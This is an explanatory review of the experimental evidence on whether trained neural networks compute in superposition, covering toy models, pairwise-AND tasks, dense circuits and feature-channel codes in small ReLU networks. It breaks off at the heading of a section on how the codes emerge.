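# Do Trained Neural Networks Compute in Superposition? The Experimental Evidence

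## What does it mean to compute in superposition, and what would count as evidence?

Computation in superposition is a way for one layer of a neural network to evaluate more nonlinear functions of its input than the layer has neurons. Many functions share each neuron, which does little harm as long as only a few of the functions matter on any one input. The idea comes from interpretability research, which tries to understand what goes on inside trained networks. It would explain why many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, a persistent difficulty in that field. Mathematicians have built networks by hand that compute in superposition, but we need experiments to tell whether training produces them. Those experiments are easy to misread, so we first need to define the terms.

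### Features, neurons and interference

A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function. In most of the small networks studied in this area, that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. The nonlinearity lets a neuron compute functions that no weighted sum can. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are each either 0 or 1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is their logical AND. A layer is a row of d such neurons. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, alternate layers of this kind (MLP layers, for "multilayer perceptron") with attention, which moves information between positions in the text.

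A feature is a property of the input whose value a network may represent or compute, for example "the text is in French". The term is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and leaned towards the last, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they conceded that this is slightly circular. Synthetic tasks avoid the problem because the experimenter chooses the features.

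The activations of d neurons form a point in d-dimensional space. In the usual picture, each feature has its own direction in that space, and the activations are the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by the feature's value. A linear readout recovers a feature by taking a weighted sum of the activations. When an experimenter fits the weights to data, the readout is called a linear probe. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so a readout for one feature picks up a little of the others. This error, called interference, stays small when the features are sparse, meaning that only a small number s of the m features are active at once.

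The smallest example stores two features in one dimension. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) take two independent features that are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and store only their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) then recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, except when both features are 1, in which case h and both outputs are 0. Readouts are usually scored by R², the share of a feature's variance that the readout explains. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. With p = 0.01, the ReLU decoder reaches an R² of about 0.99 for each feature. The best linear readout reaches 0.5, however rare the features are.

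Training produces arrangements like this without anyone designing them. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were dense, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Their comparison model without the ReLU always stored only as many features as it had dimensions.

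### Storing features and computing with them

The discussion so far concerns storage, or representation in superposition, in which feature values pass through a narrow layer and are recovered afterwards. To compute in superposition, a layer must calculate more functions than it has neurons, where each function's output can't be written as a weighted sum of the layer's inputs.

Elhage and colleagues trained the first example, a network with 40 hidden neurons that had to output the absolute values of 100 features. The direct method uses two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can handle 20 features. The trained network used each neuron for one feature when features were common, but for several when each feature was active one time in a thousand. This shows that sharing can arise in training, but it is weak evidence of how many functions the network computed well,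 because the loss weighted the i-th feature by 0.8ⁱ, which gives the features beyond the twentieth only about 1 percent of the total weight.

Later work has mostly used a cleaner test, the pairwise-AND task, which the literature calls "Universal-AND". The inputs are m boolean features, of which at most s are on, and the AND of every pair must be linearly readable from d neurons. Using one neuron per pair would take m(m − 1)/2 neurons, or 4,950 for m = 100.

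Hand-built networks need far fewer neurons. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with a bias of −1, so that it is active only when at least two inputs in its subset are on. Averaging the neurons connected to both members of a pair then estimates that pair's AND. For a fixed s and a fixed error, the required width grows only as a power of log m. It grows roughly as √m if the inputs themselves arrive in superposition, and roughly as m^(2/3) for deep circuits of width m, which need extra layers to clean up accumulated error. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), Adler and Shavit study networks that must compute any list of m′ ANDs the designer chooses. About √m′ neurons suffice, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that an architecture of constant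 depth and weight precision needs nearly that many if it must handle every such list. Storing m′ results without computing them takes only about log m′ dimensions. These results establish only that suitable weights exist and how the required width grows, and that width can still be very large. Shi and colleagues point out that the factor log⁸ m in the first construction is already about 25 billion at a million inputs.

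The blog post *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* describes a toy network that receives a first name and a last name and decides whether they form the name of one of eight famous athletes. Each of its six neurons covers four athletes and is active when the input contains a first name and a last name from those four, whether or not the two match. Exactly three neurons cover each athlete, and these three are the athlete's codeword, the set of neurons that jointly carry one function. The input "Peyton Manning" activates all three neurons of Manning's codeword and passes a threshold of 2.5, while "Peyton Ruth" activates only two and fails. The six neurons together check eight conjunctions, and none is dedicated to a single one. The same scheme handles 64 athletes with 12 neurons.

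### Derivation: what "more functions than neurons" can mean

Computing more functions than a layer has neurons is trivial if weighted sums count as separate functions, since two neurons with outputs a and b already give infinitely many. If the functions must be linearly independent, a layer of d neurons can make at most d + 1 of them exactly readable, because a linear readout computes only a weighted sum of the d activations plus a constant. Claims about computation in superposition are therefore claims about approximate readout, and much depends on how one measures the error.

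Suppose the measure is squared error. The argument needs only elementary linear algebra. Take K output functions and rescale each to mean 0 and variance 1 over the distribution of inputs. Treat them as vectors, with covariance as the inner product. If the outputs are uncorrelated, they are K unit vectors at right angles to one another. The linear readouts of d neurons span a space of at most d dimensions, and the best R² for an output is the squared length of its projection onto that space. For perpendicular unit vectors these squared lengths add up to at most d (Bessel's inequality). So

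R²₁ + R²₂ + … + R²_K ≤ d.

Under a linear readout, the R² values of all features can sum to at most the number of neurons. Shi and colleagues state the equivalent limit for stored features, and their case of two features in one dimension, each with an R² of 0.5, reaches it exactly.

Suppose m = 100 and exactly two inputs are on, with every pair equally likely. Exactly one of the 4,950 ANDs is then true at a time. Any two ANDs have a correlation of −1/4,949, which raises the limit by a negligible factor. With d = 1,000 neurons, the mean R² over all ANDs can be at most about 1,000/4,950, or 0.20. If each input is instead on independently with probability 0.02, ANDs that share an input become slightly correlated, but the limit rises only to about 0.23.

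A network can reach the ceiling without sharing neurons between ANDs. If 1,000 neurons each compute one AND, those 1,000 ANDs have an R² of 1 and the other 3,950 have an R² of about 0, so the mean is 0.20. Under squared error with a linear readout, a network that shares neurons can at best match this mean.

But the two solutions differ greatly in what one can do with them. If a layer spreads its budget evenly, every AND has an R² of 0.20. The best readout for a given AND then returns about 0.20 when that AND is true, and on the other 4,949 inputs it scatters around zero with a typical size of about 0.006. A threshold at 0.1 separates the two cases by a wide margin, so every AND may well be classified correctly. (The count does not settle whether a layer of ReLU neurons can spread its activations this evenly.) If one multiplies the readout by five, so that it returns about 1 for a true AND,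 the typical interference is still only about 0.03. But the R² drops to roughly −3, which is worse than always answering 0, because the AND is true on only one input in 4,950 and the small errors on all the others add up to more than the gain on that one.

In the network without sharing, every neuron outputs zero for the 3,950 inputs whose pair has no neuron, so no readout, linear or nonlinear, can tell those inputs apart. The shared solution therefore does better on a criterion based on thresholds or on the largest error, while neither solution does better on squared error.

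Thresholds also have a weakness, at least for ANDs. A layer of 100 neurons that merely copied its inputs would pass, because (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1/4 is above 1/2 only when both inputs are on. But copying cannot get the error below 1/4 on every input. For any weighted sum of the inputs, the values at "neither on" and "both on" add up to the same total as the values at "only the first on" and "only the second on". For AND, the two totals should be 1 and 0, so at least one of the four values is off by 1/4 or more. For exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of the two inputs is on, the totals should be 0 and 2, so at least one value is off by 1/2 or more, and even a threshold fails. Hänni and colleagues therefore require an error below some ε on every input. They show that when a threshold can only barely separate features, a further MLP layer may be unable to make even the AND of those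 features separable.

Two training results are consistent with this. Elhage and colleagues obtained sharing under squared error, but their networks end in a ReLU, which clips negative interference to zero, and the budget applies only to linear readouts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. They obtained a solution that appears to handle all 100 by replacing squared error with the mean fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large errors much more heavily than many small ones.

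### Four grades of evidence

Two common observations are weaker evidence of computation in superposition than they seem. The first is that neurons respond to several unrelated things. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, lists three ways this can happen without superposition. In the simplest, the features lie along perpendicular directions that do not line up with the neurons. If two perpendicular features are rotated 45 degrees from the neurons, both neurons respond to both features, but the features do not overlap and nothing is lost. The second observation is a lower loss than a network with one neuron per function could reach. An earlier network trained to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons had such a loss, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the advantage to unintended mixing of the inputs in the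 training targets. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared without it.

More direct evidence comes in four grades. In grade 1, the lowest, a linear probe fitted on some inputs and tested on others recovers the function from the layer's activations within a stated error. If this holds for more functions than the layer has neurons, the layer makes them available. This does not show that training put them there, since a sufficiently wide layer with random weights also makes every pairwise AND readable, as Hänni and colleagues prove.

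Grade 2 therefore requires a probe to perform better on the trained network than on a network of the same shape with random or shuffled weights. The probe must get the same amount of data in both cases, and the error measure must be able to detect the difference. The mean R² in the example above could not have distinguished a shared solution from a dedicated one. A gain over the baseline shows that training changed something relevant, but the change might only be a better scaling of the activations.

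For grade 3, the weights must show a learned mechanism in which each function has a codeword, neurons belong to several codewords, and a readout combines the neurons. An account of this kind should also predict something it was not fitted to, such as which inputs the network will get wrong. Correct outputs are not enough, because two neurons can solve the athlete task for any number of athletes, provided no two athletes share a first or last name. Each first name gets its own number, and the matching last name gets the negative of that number. The sum is zero only for a true pair, so the neurons ReLU(sum) and ReLU(−sum) detect any mismatch. This network computes one function, "the names do not match", and retains nothing about which athlete was in the input. Training six neurons on the task produced a mixture of the two methods.

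At grade 4, later computation in the network uses the result. A probe can read a function that plays no part in what the network does next, so testing for this requires an intervention. The experimenter changes the activations so that the readout of one function changes, then checks whether the output changes as that function would require. Editing one codeword also disturbs every other function that uses the same neurons, so the experiment needs a control for that.

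The grades are not strictly cumulative. A later layer could learn to use functions that happen to be readable from nearly random weights, which would meet grade 4 without meeting grade 2 or 3. Shi and colleagues, who rank claims about features on a finer, six-level scale, likewise warn against treating their levels as a chain of implications. How hard each grade is to reach also depends on the network. In a toy task, the trained output layer relies on the functions by design, so use is seldom in doubt and the mechanism is the open question. In a language model, nobody knows in advance which functions to look for, and readability is the easiest to establish, while mechanism and use are the hardest.

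## Do small networks trained on all pairwise ANDs learn to share neurons?

Small networks trained on all pairwise ANDs learned to share neurons in the one published experiment that tests this directly. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks to output the AND of every pair of 100 sparse inputs and found that every hidden neuron contributed to every output. This happened even when the hidden layer was wide enough to give each AND its own neuron. But a hidden layer with random, untrained weights gives a similar result with somewhat higher loss, so it is less clear how much of the sharing comes from training.

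### The task and the loss

The network has one hidden layer and a linear readout:

y = ReLU(Wv + b)

z = Ry + c

Here v holds the m inputs, each 0 or 1; y holds the activations of the d neurons; and z holds the outputs. Training adjusts the weights W and R and the constants b and c. For convenience, z has m² entries, one for every ordered pair of inputs, although for m = 100 there are only 4,950 different ANDs. Most runs use m = 100, d = 1,000 and s = 3, and each training example has exactly three inputs on, chosen at random. Newgas also shows the learned weights for widths from 20 to 10,000. All the networks trained for 6,000 epochs with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero.

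The loss needs an adjustment because true ANDs are so rare. When three inputs are on, 3 of the 4,950 pairs have both inputs on, 291 have exactly one on, and 4,656 have neither on, so a network that always answers 0 is almost always right. Newgas reweights the squared error so that the three cases contribute equally in expectation. An error on a true AND then counts about 1,550 times as much as one on a pair with both inputs off, and 97 times as much as one on a pair with one input on. The paper's justification is that the readout stands in for the rest of a larger network, which would need many boolean operations and would also put uneven pressure on them.

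The reweighting also removes the limit derived in the previous section, where the R² values of all outputs could sum to at most d. That limit applies when all outputs are scored on the same distribution of inputs, but the reweighted loss in effect scores each AND on its own distribution, in which the AND is true a third of the time. Sharing neurons can then lower the loss considerably, but so can much simpler solutions. For example, if 100 neurons copy the inputs and the readout for each pair is (v₁ + v₂)/2 − 1/6, the reweighted squared error is 1/18, or about 0.056, which is an R² of 0.75 for each of the 4,950 ANDs. If 1,000 neurons instead compute one AND each, and the readout guesses 1/3 for the other ANDs, the error is about 0.18. A low loss on this task therefore does not show that a network computes ANDs, and checking whether it does requires looking at the weights.

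### Two weight values per neuron

When the inputs are sparse, each trained neuron's input weights take only two values, an upper value u and a lower value l, and which inputs get which value looks random. Newgas gives u = 0.1, l = −0.25 and p = 0.75 as representative, where p is the share of inputs that get the upper value. That is a 3 to 1 ratio, although Newgas elsewhere calls the balance "roughly even". Each neuron's weights average close to zero. Only the signs and the ratio of u to l matter, since the readout can rescale everything.

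The hand-built network of Hänni and colleagues also uses two weight values, 1 and 0, and in very large networks the 1s are rare, so each AND depends on only a few neurons. In the trained network, no weight is zero, so every neuron responds to all 100 inputs, and the readout for each AND uses all the neurons. The codeword of an AND is therefore the whole layer, and ANDs differ in which neurons the readout adds and which it subtracts.

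### How four classes of neurons make an AND

For two inputs, v₁ and v₂, each neuron has one of two weights on each input, so there are four classes of neurons. The value of p determines the share of neurons in each class, and the last two columns give the numbers for d = 1,000.

| Class | Weight on v₁ | Weight on v₂ | Share of neurons | Neurons | Readout weight per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
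| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | p² = 0.5625 | 562 | +0.007 |
| B1 | 0.1 | −0.25 | p(1 − p) = 0.1875 | 188 | −0.021 |
| B2 | −0.25 | 0.1 | p(1 − p) = 0.1875 | 188 | −0.021 |
| C | −0.25 | −0.25 | (1 − p)² = 0.0625 | 62 | +0.064 |

The paper gives class C the share p(1 − p), which must be a slip, because the four shares would then add up to 1.125.

If we ignore the other inputs for now and set the bias to 0.05, as the paper does, a class A neuron outputs 0.05 when both inputs are off, 0.15 when one is on, and 0.25 when both are on. A class C neuron outputs 0.05 when both are off and 0 otherwise, because a single weight of −0.25 makes its sum negative. The table shows each class's average output and the combination that the readout computes.

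| Average output | Both inputs off | Only v₁ on | Only v₂ on | Both inputs on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Class B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Class C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout, 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the AND. The readout produces it by giving each class a total weight of 4 or −4, split evenly among its neurons, so a neuron in the small class C gets nine times the weight of one in class A. Trained readouts follow this pattern. Newgas plots each neuron of a network with d = 2,000 by its weights on two inputs and colours it by its readout weight for their AND. The four classes sit in the four corners, and class C neurons have the largest positive weights.

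The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Let g(x) be the average output of a neuron when v₁ and v₂ together add x to its sum, averaged over whatever the other inputs do. If both inputs are off, every class averages g(0), and the combination A + C − B1 − B2 is zero. If only v₁ is on, classes A and B1 average g(u), while B2 and C average g(l), and the combination is again zero. If both are on, it equals

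g(2u) − 2g(u + l) + g(2l).

The three points 2u, u + l and 2l are evenly spaced, so this quantity measures how much g bends between them. It would be zero for a linear neuron. The ReLU makes g curve upwards, so the value is positive, and the readout can scale it to 1. This requires only that interference from the other inputs has the same distribution in all four classes, which holds on average if the weights are assigned at random.

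Combining the same four classes differently gives any other truth table, including XOR. With three inputs there are eight classes, enough for any function of three inputs, though Newgas notes that the error then grows quickly.

### How large the errors are

When three inputs are on, inputs other than v₁ and v₂ affect the readout substantially. If v₁ and v₂ are both off, a neuron with the representative weights outputs 0.35 when all three active inputs have the upper weight, which happens with probability 0.42, and 0 otherwise. The four class averages are equal in expectation, but they differ slightly by chance because each class has a limited number of neurons. With d = 1,000, this gives the readout in the table above a typical error of about 0.12. The typical error is 0.06 when only one of v₁ and v₂ is on. When both are on, the readout is about 1.05, with a scatter of 0.03.

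The reweighted squared error is then about 0.007, roughly an eighth of the error from copying the inputs. This estimate assumes the idealised weights and an even split within each class, and a trained readout could do somewhat better. A threshold at one half would classify nearly all pairs correctly. But the calculation doesn't bound the worst-case error, and there are so many combinations of inputs and pairs that the threshold would misclassify some. Newgas also scores the networks by average loss, whereas the constructions of Hänni and colleagues guarantee a small error on every sparse input.

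### Why a dense circuit rather than a sparse one?

Newgas argues that the dense circuit has lower error than the sparse construction. The argument compares the variance of the two readouts. Each neuron's sum contains an interference term, the total of its weights on the other active inputs. There are at most s such inputs, each contributing u or l, so the variance of this term is about

(u − l)² · s · p(1 − p).

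At the representative values with s = 3, its standard deviation is 0.26, about as large as the signal of 0.25 in the truth table. The readout therefore has to average over many neurons.

In the sparse construction, each input connects to a neuron with probability p = log² m/√d, so the readout for an AND averages about dp² neurons. Each neuron has fairly little noise because few of the other active inputs reach it, but the average is over a small group. The variance of this average is about s/(dp), which is of order s/√d ignoring logarithms.

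The dense circuit has a variance of order s²/d. Averaging over all d neurons would by itself give s/d, but the circuit also has to subtract classes from one another, and the difference between them shrinks as interference grows. More active inputs spread out the neurons' sums, so fewer neurons are close to the bend in the ReLU, where the classes differ. The readout weights have to grow like √s to compensate, which multiplies the variance by s. The dense circuit therefore has lower variance if s grows more slowly than √d/log² m.

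This derivation relies on several approximations that the paper acknowledges it does not prove rigorously. It treats the interference as independent of the two inputs and assumes that the ReLU changes the variance by a constant factor. It also does not explain the particular values of u, l and p. As written, the formula for the dense variance is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is smallest for an even mix, but the trained networks tend toward 3 to 1. One guess, from the discussion under an earlier forum post on the same experiment, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* (March 2025), is that the skew makes ANDs more accurate and other truth tables less accurate.

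The comparison is also a poor guide to networks of the size that Newgas trained. With m = 100 and d = 1,000, the formula for the sparse construction gives a connection probability of p = 0.67 (using natural logarithms), so most weights would be 1 and the circuit would not be sparse. The probability falls to 0.1 only at about 45,000 neurons, nine times the number of ANDs. The crossover √d/log² m is about 1.5, below the s = 3 of the main experiments. The formulas leave out constant factors, so these values don't refute the argument, but they do mean that it cannot explain why the dense circuit appeared here. The comparison also changes the readout as well as the weights. A network with weights of 0 and 1 has four classes for each pair too, and its readout could subtract B1 and B2 in the same way.

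Weight decay may be the better explanation, and Newgas proposes it too. It penalises large weights more than small ones, so it favours spreading a computation over many neurons. The clearest evidence comes from layers with 4,950 neurons or more, where each AND could have its own neuron, with no interference. Newgas found no sign of this solution. The forum post attributes the network's preference for a dense circuit, which is a little noisier, to weight decay.

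A rough calculation supports this. In the solution with one neuron per AND, each neuron needs two input weights of 1 and, because z lists ordered pairs, two readout weights of 1. The squares add up to 4 per neuron, or 19,800 for the whole network. For a dense circuit of the same width with the representative weights, scaled to minimize the total, the squares of W and R add up to about 6,500. The dense circuit's weight decay penalty is therefore about a third as large, but it has a typical error of roughly 0.05 on pairs with both inputs off. Which solution has the lower total loss depends on the strength of the weight decay. Without weight decay, the exact solution would have the lower loss.

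The wide networks shared neurons even though they had at least as many neurons as functions to compute. Polysemantic neurons in a trained network are therefore not in themselves evidence that it had too few neurons, which is the usual explanation for sharing.

### Where the circuit breaks down

The dense circuit depends on sparse inputs. For m = 100, Newgas found that networks tended to learn other solutions starting at about s = 10, especially when d was no larger than m. Some learned a purely additive readout, roughly z = 0.4(v₁ + v₂). Others left W close to its random initial values and relied entirely on the readout.

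The factor is 0.4 because that multiple of v₁ + v₂ comes closest to the AND under the reweighted loss when the readout has no constant. The outputs are then 0, 0.4 and 0.8 for zero, one and two active inputs, and the reweighted squared error is 0.067. Adding a constant would lower the error to 0.056, the same as the copying solution above. The network had a constant available in c, and it is unclear why it did not use it fully, though the paper describes the formula as only approximate.

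The variance formula also predicts that the dense circuit loses its advantage at about this point. Going from s = 3 to s = 10 multiplies s²/d by about eleven, which raises the estimated error at d = 1,000 from 0.007 to between 0.07 and 0.08, slightly above that of the additive solution. Both estimates are rough, so the agreement with the observed threshold may be partly luck. In narrower layers the dense circuit should fail at a smaller s, though an additive readout also becomes less accurate below 100 neurons, which are too few to copy 100 inputs exactly.

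At s = 50 and d = 100, the readout chart no longer shows the class C neurons, which have low weights on both inputs but a positive readout weight, and the weights are spread more evenly over their range. Newgas did not run a full sweep over sparsity, so the boundary between the solutions is known only roughly. The experiments also did not test the formula, and the forum post leaves open whether the loss follows the predicted variance as s and d change.

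### How much does training contribute?

In the most important control, Newgas froze the first layer, W, at random values and trained only the readout. A network with 10,000 neurons produced a similar pattern of readout weights. According to the forum post, the loss was also similar, worse only by a constant factor. The convexity argument above shows why. When every neuron has random weights, for any pair of inputs some neurons will have high weights on both, some low weights on both, and some one of each. Adding the outputs of the first two groups and subtracting those of the third gives an AND, whatever the exact distribution of the weights. Hänni and colleagues use the same signs in their proof about random layers.

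By the previous section's grades of evidence, the trained networks clearly reach grade 1, and they reach grade 2 because learned weights beat random ones. The gain is modest, however, and comes from replacing a random spread of weights with two values. A randomly initialised layer already shares neurons, so training kept and improved that arrangement rather than having to discover it.

For grade 3, the experiment provides an explicit account of the weights and a readout that matches it, which is more than a probe score could give. The account has not yet predicted which inputs the network gets wrong, and the form of the weights may be specific to this setting. When *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* mixed inputs of different sparsity in training, the weights fell less neatly into two values. A network forced to use two values per neuron trained more slowly than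 an unrestricted one. Newgas doubts that weights this regular would appear outside toy models and offers another reading, that any boolean function of sparse features can be read out with some error once the features lie along sufficiently random directions.

The large readout matrix is a further reason for caution. At d = 1,000, W has 100,000 weights and R has 10 million. Each AND has its own 1,000 readout weights to distinguish it from the others. The experiment was deliberately designed to make neurons scarce and leave parameters plentiful, so it does not test whether networks can compute this many functions with few parameters, which is what Adler and Shavit's lower bound concerns. In a real network, the next layer also has limited width and could read only some of the ANDs at once. Newgas regards the readout as a stand-in for a probe, or for later layers that need a large share of the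 ANDs.

The inputs and outputs are also simpler than in a language model. Each input has its own entry in v and each output its own entry in z, so neither is in superposition. The paper therefore calls its subject "compressed computation" and keeps "computation in superposition" for networks that work directly on overlapping features. The narrower networks do compute in superposition by the definition used here, but their first layer never receives inputs that already contain interference. Such interference also raises the width that the hand-built networks need. We don't yet know whether training would still find the dense circuit if the inputs contained interference, and the forum post suggests trying inputs in superposition, or at least noisy ones.

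### Other training runs

There seems to be no independent replication of the finding that networks trained on all pairwise ANDs share every neuron. The September 2026 survey by Shi and colleagues discusses several trained examples of computation in superposition, including the absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues and networks that learn particular AND formulas, but none trained on all pairwise ANDs. The evidence for the finding therefore comes from one author's work, in the forum post and the later paper.

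In *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025), Newgas trained a network to memorise a table of random bits, limiting its dimensions to force some sharing. The network solved the task fully, and its solution was again fairly spread out across all the neurons. Over a reasonable range of sizes, it could store about 2 bits per parameter. The best hand-built solutions reached only 1.58, so part of the learned mechanism remains unexplained. The result supports the idea that trained networks tend to spread computation out, but it is weak evidence about ANDs because a table of random bits has no sparse features to combine.

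Both tasks require the network to compute all the outputs at once, either every entry of the table or the AND of every pair. When every pair matters equally, nothing in training pushes a neuron to specialise in a few of them. The forum post lists a loss that covers only a subset of the ANDs among the cases it did not explore.

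## What do networks learn when only some combinations of inputs matter?

When only a few of the possible ANDs matter, small trained networks tend to give each one its own group of neurons, and the groups overlap. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, found this in networks trained on boolean formulas such as (x₃ AND x₆) OR (x₂ AND x₄). These networks are closer to the hand-built constructions than to the dense circuit Newgas found, in which every neuron contributes to every AND. But a network can often get a formula's single true-or-false answer right without computing each AND, and a network trained on a similar task with pairs of names partly did so.

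### Feature channels

The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The basic design has one output, which should be high when the formula is true. For the AND of x₃ and x₆, each neuron in a group gives both inputs the same positive weight, so it computes ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − b) when no other input is on. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit call this group the AND's feature channel, which is the same as the codeword in earlier sections.

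In a small hand-made example, four neurons compute six ANDs on twelve inputs. Each AND gets a different pair of neurons, and four neurons form exactly six pairs.

| AND | Neurons |
|---|---|
| x₁ AND x₂ | 1, 2 |
| x₃ AND x₄ | 1, 3 |
| x₅ AND x₆ | 1, 4 |
| x₇ AND x₈ | 2, 3 |
| x₉ AND x₁₀ | 2, 4 |
| x₁₁ AND x₁₂ | 3, 4 |

Each neuron has a weight of 1 on the inputs of its three ANDs and a bias of −1, so neuron 1 computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆ − 1). The output is "true" if the sum of the four neurons exceeds 1.5.

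If x₁ and x₂ are on, neurons 1 and 2 each output 1, so the total is 2 and the network correctly answers "true". If x₁ and x₃ are on, only neuron 1 receives both, so the total is 1 and the network correctly answers "false". The network correctly classifies all 66 possible inputs with exactly two variables on. A threshold can also read each of the six ANDs from the four neurons. For example, the average of neurons 1 and 2 is 1 when x₁ AND x₂ holds, and at most 0.5 for any other two active inputs.

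When x₁, x₃ and x₅ are on, no AND is true, but neuron 1 receives three active inputs and outputs 2, so the network returns "true". Any three inputs from three different ANDs cause the same error. The code relies on sparse inputs, with at most two on at a time.

### Reading the codes from the weights

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit identify the channels from the signs of the weights. They arrange the weight matrix so that the inputs of each AND are next to each other, then look at each neuron's weights on each group. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) uses ANDs of four inputs and states the full criterion. A neuron carries a code for an AND if its four weights on that AND's inputs are positive, its bias is negative and its output weight is positive. Such a neuron is a soft AND, because several inputs must be active to overcome the bias.

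Other formulas produce other sign patterns. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit trained a network with 16 neurons and 32 inputs on ANDs of four inputs, one of them negated, as in "x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and not x₄". The weights were positive on the three plain inputs and negative on the negated one. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) describes neurons with negative output weights, which lower the output when active, as having one positive input weight and three negative ones. Such a neuron is most active when the input with the positive weight is on and the other three are off, which is evidence that the AND is false. It is inactive when all four are on.

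Short sign patterns are common by chance, so a single match is weak evidence of a code. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit begin with a network of 16 neurons and a formula of eight ANDs, which gives 128 neuron-AND pairs. If the signs are random, all the weights are positive in 32 pairs on average when each AND has two inputs, and in 8 when each has four. With four inputs, a quarter of random patterns have one positive and three negative weights, because any of the four inputs can be the positive one. A claim about codes therefore needs a comparison with random patterns, which Adler, Alistarh and Shavit make. The claim is stronger when an AND has matching signs on several neurons with large weights.

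The signs of the weights also leave out part of the mechanism. In the network with negated inputs, the positive codes of two ANDs overlapped on two neurons, and one AND had smaller weights there. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit say this is no coincidence. The two codes would look equal on those neurons if described only by sign, although the network had in effect reduced one AND's share of them. Bebchuk and Shavit also find mixed patterns, such as two positive and two negative weights, in trained networks with most of their weights removed. These patterns belong to neither standard family, and they treat them as additional structure.

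### ANDs of ORs

Feature channels can also handle ANDs of ORs, such as (x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₃ OR x₄). By De Morgan's law, this formula is false exactly when x₁ and x₂ are both off or x₃ and x₄ are both off, so it is the negation of an OR of ANDs of the negated inputs. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit trained networks on such formulas and give this explanation.

In the simplest version, a neuron with weights of −1 on x₁ and x₂ and a bias of +1 computes ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), which is 1 only when both inputs are off. A negative output weight then lowers the answer. The same overlapping codes work with the signs reversed, but neurons can now be shared with little interference only if few inputs are off at once, rather than on.

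### How many ANDs fit

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit trained networks with 16, 32 and 64 neurons on formulas with between 2 and 64 ANDs. They also derived limits on how many codewords, the sets of neurons that represent each AND, a layer can hold before overlaps cause errors. Counting pairs of neurons shows why a limit exists. Suppose every codeword has four neurons, and two codewords may share at most one. Each codeword then contains six pairs, and no pair may appear in two codewords. Sixteen neurons form 120 pairs, so at most 120/6 = 20 codewords fit, compared with four if they shared no neurons. With 64 neurons, the limit is 336 codewords, compared with 16 without sharing.

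The argument gives an upper bound under one rule, but it does not show whether training finds such an arrangement. It also does not account for how many inputs are on at once, which determines how much an overlap hurts performance.

Many of the formulas had few ANDs relative to the number of neurons in the layer. A network that computes eight ANDs with 16 neurons has fewer functions than neurons, so it does not compute in superposition by the definition used here, even though individual neurons contribute to several ANDs. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit remark that they do not really achieve superposition.

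Kong and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the earlier paper's authors, measured how sharing neurons among ANDs affects accuracy. They trained 8 neurons on a formula of eight ANDs with four inputs each, 32 inputs in total. The network reached 78.7 percent test accuracy, and its weights showed clear codes for only four of the eight ANDs. They then split each neuron into two, gave each half a disjoint part of the original neuron's input weights, and continued training with the same number of nonzero weights. Accuracy rose to 99.4 percent when the split kept the inputs of each AND together and to 88.7 percent when the split was random.

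A random split improves accuracy about half as much as the informed split, even though it often separates the inputs of an AND. If each neuron's 32 inputs fall at random into two halves of 16, the four inputs of a given AND stay together only about one time in ten. With eight original neurons, about 40 percent of the ANDs would then have no neuron that receives all four inputs. Collisions fall much faster. Kong and colleagues estimate that splitting each neuron into α pieces divides the expected number of neurons receiving all the inputs of two given ANDs by α²ᵏ⁻¹, where k is the number of inputs per AND. For α = 2 and k = 4, that is a factor of 128. The random split thus damages some codes but removes nearly all the complete overlaps between them.

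Kong and colleagues conclude that the small network was limited because its neurons had to share features. Interference clearly hurt the network, but sharing was not necessary. With eight neurons, each of the eight ANDs can have its own, for example ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3), and the sum of these neurons is correct on every input. This solution uses 32 of the 256 available input weights, but training did not find it. The wide networks in the pairwise-AND experiment also shared neurons that they could have dedicated, but they still reached a low loss, whereas this network got one answer in five wrong.

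Longer formulas make the problem worse. With the layer fixed at 8 neurons, the relative gain from splitting first rose with the number of ANDs, which suggests growing interference in the unsplit network. Beyond about 16 ANDs the gain levelled off, so even two or four times as many neurons could not separate the codes.

### How the codes emerge

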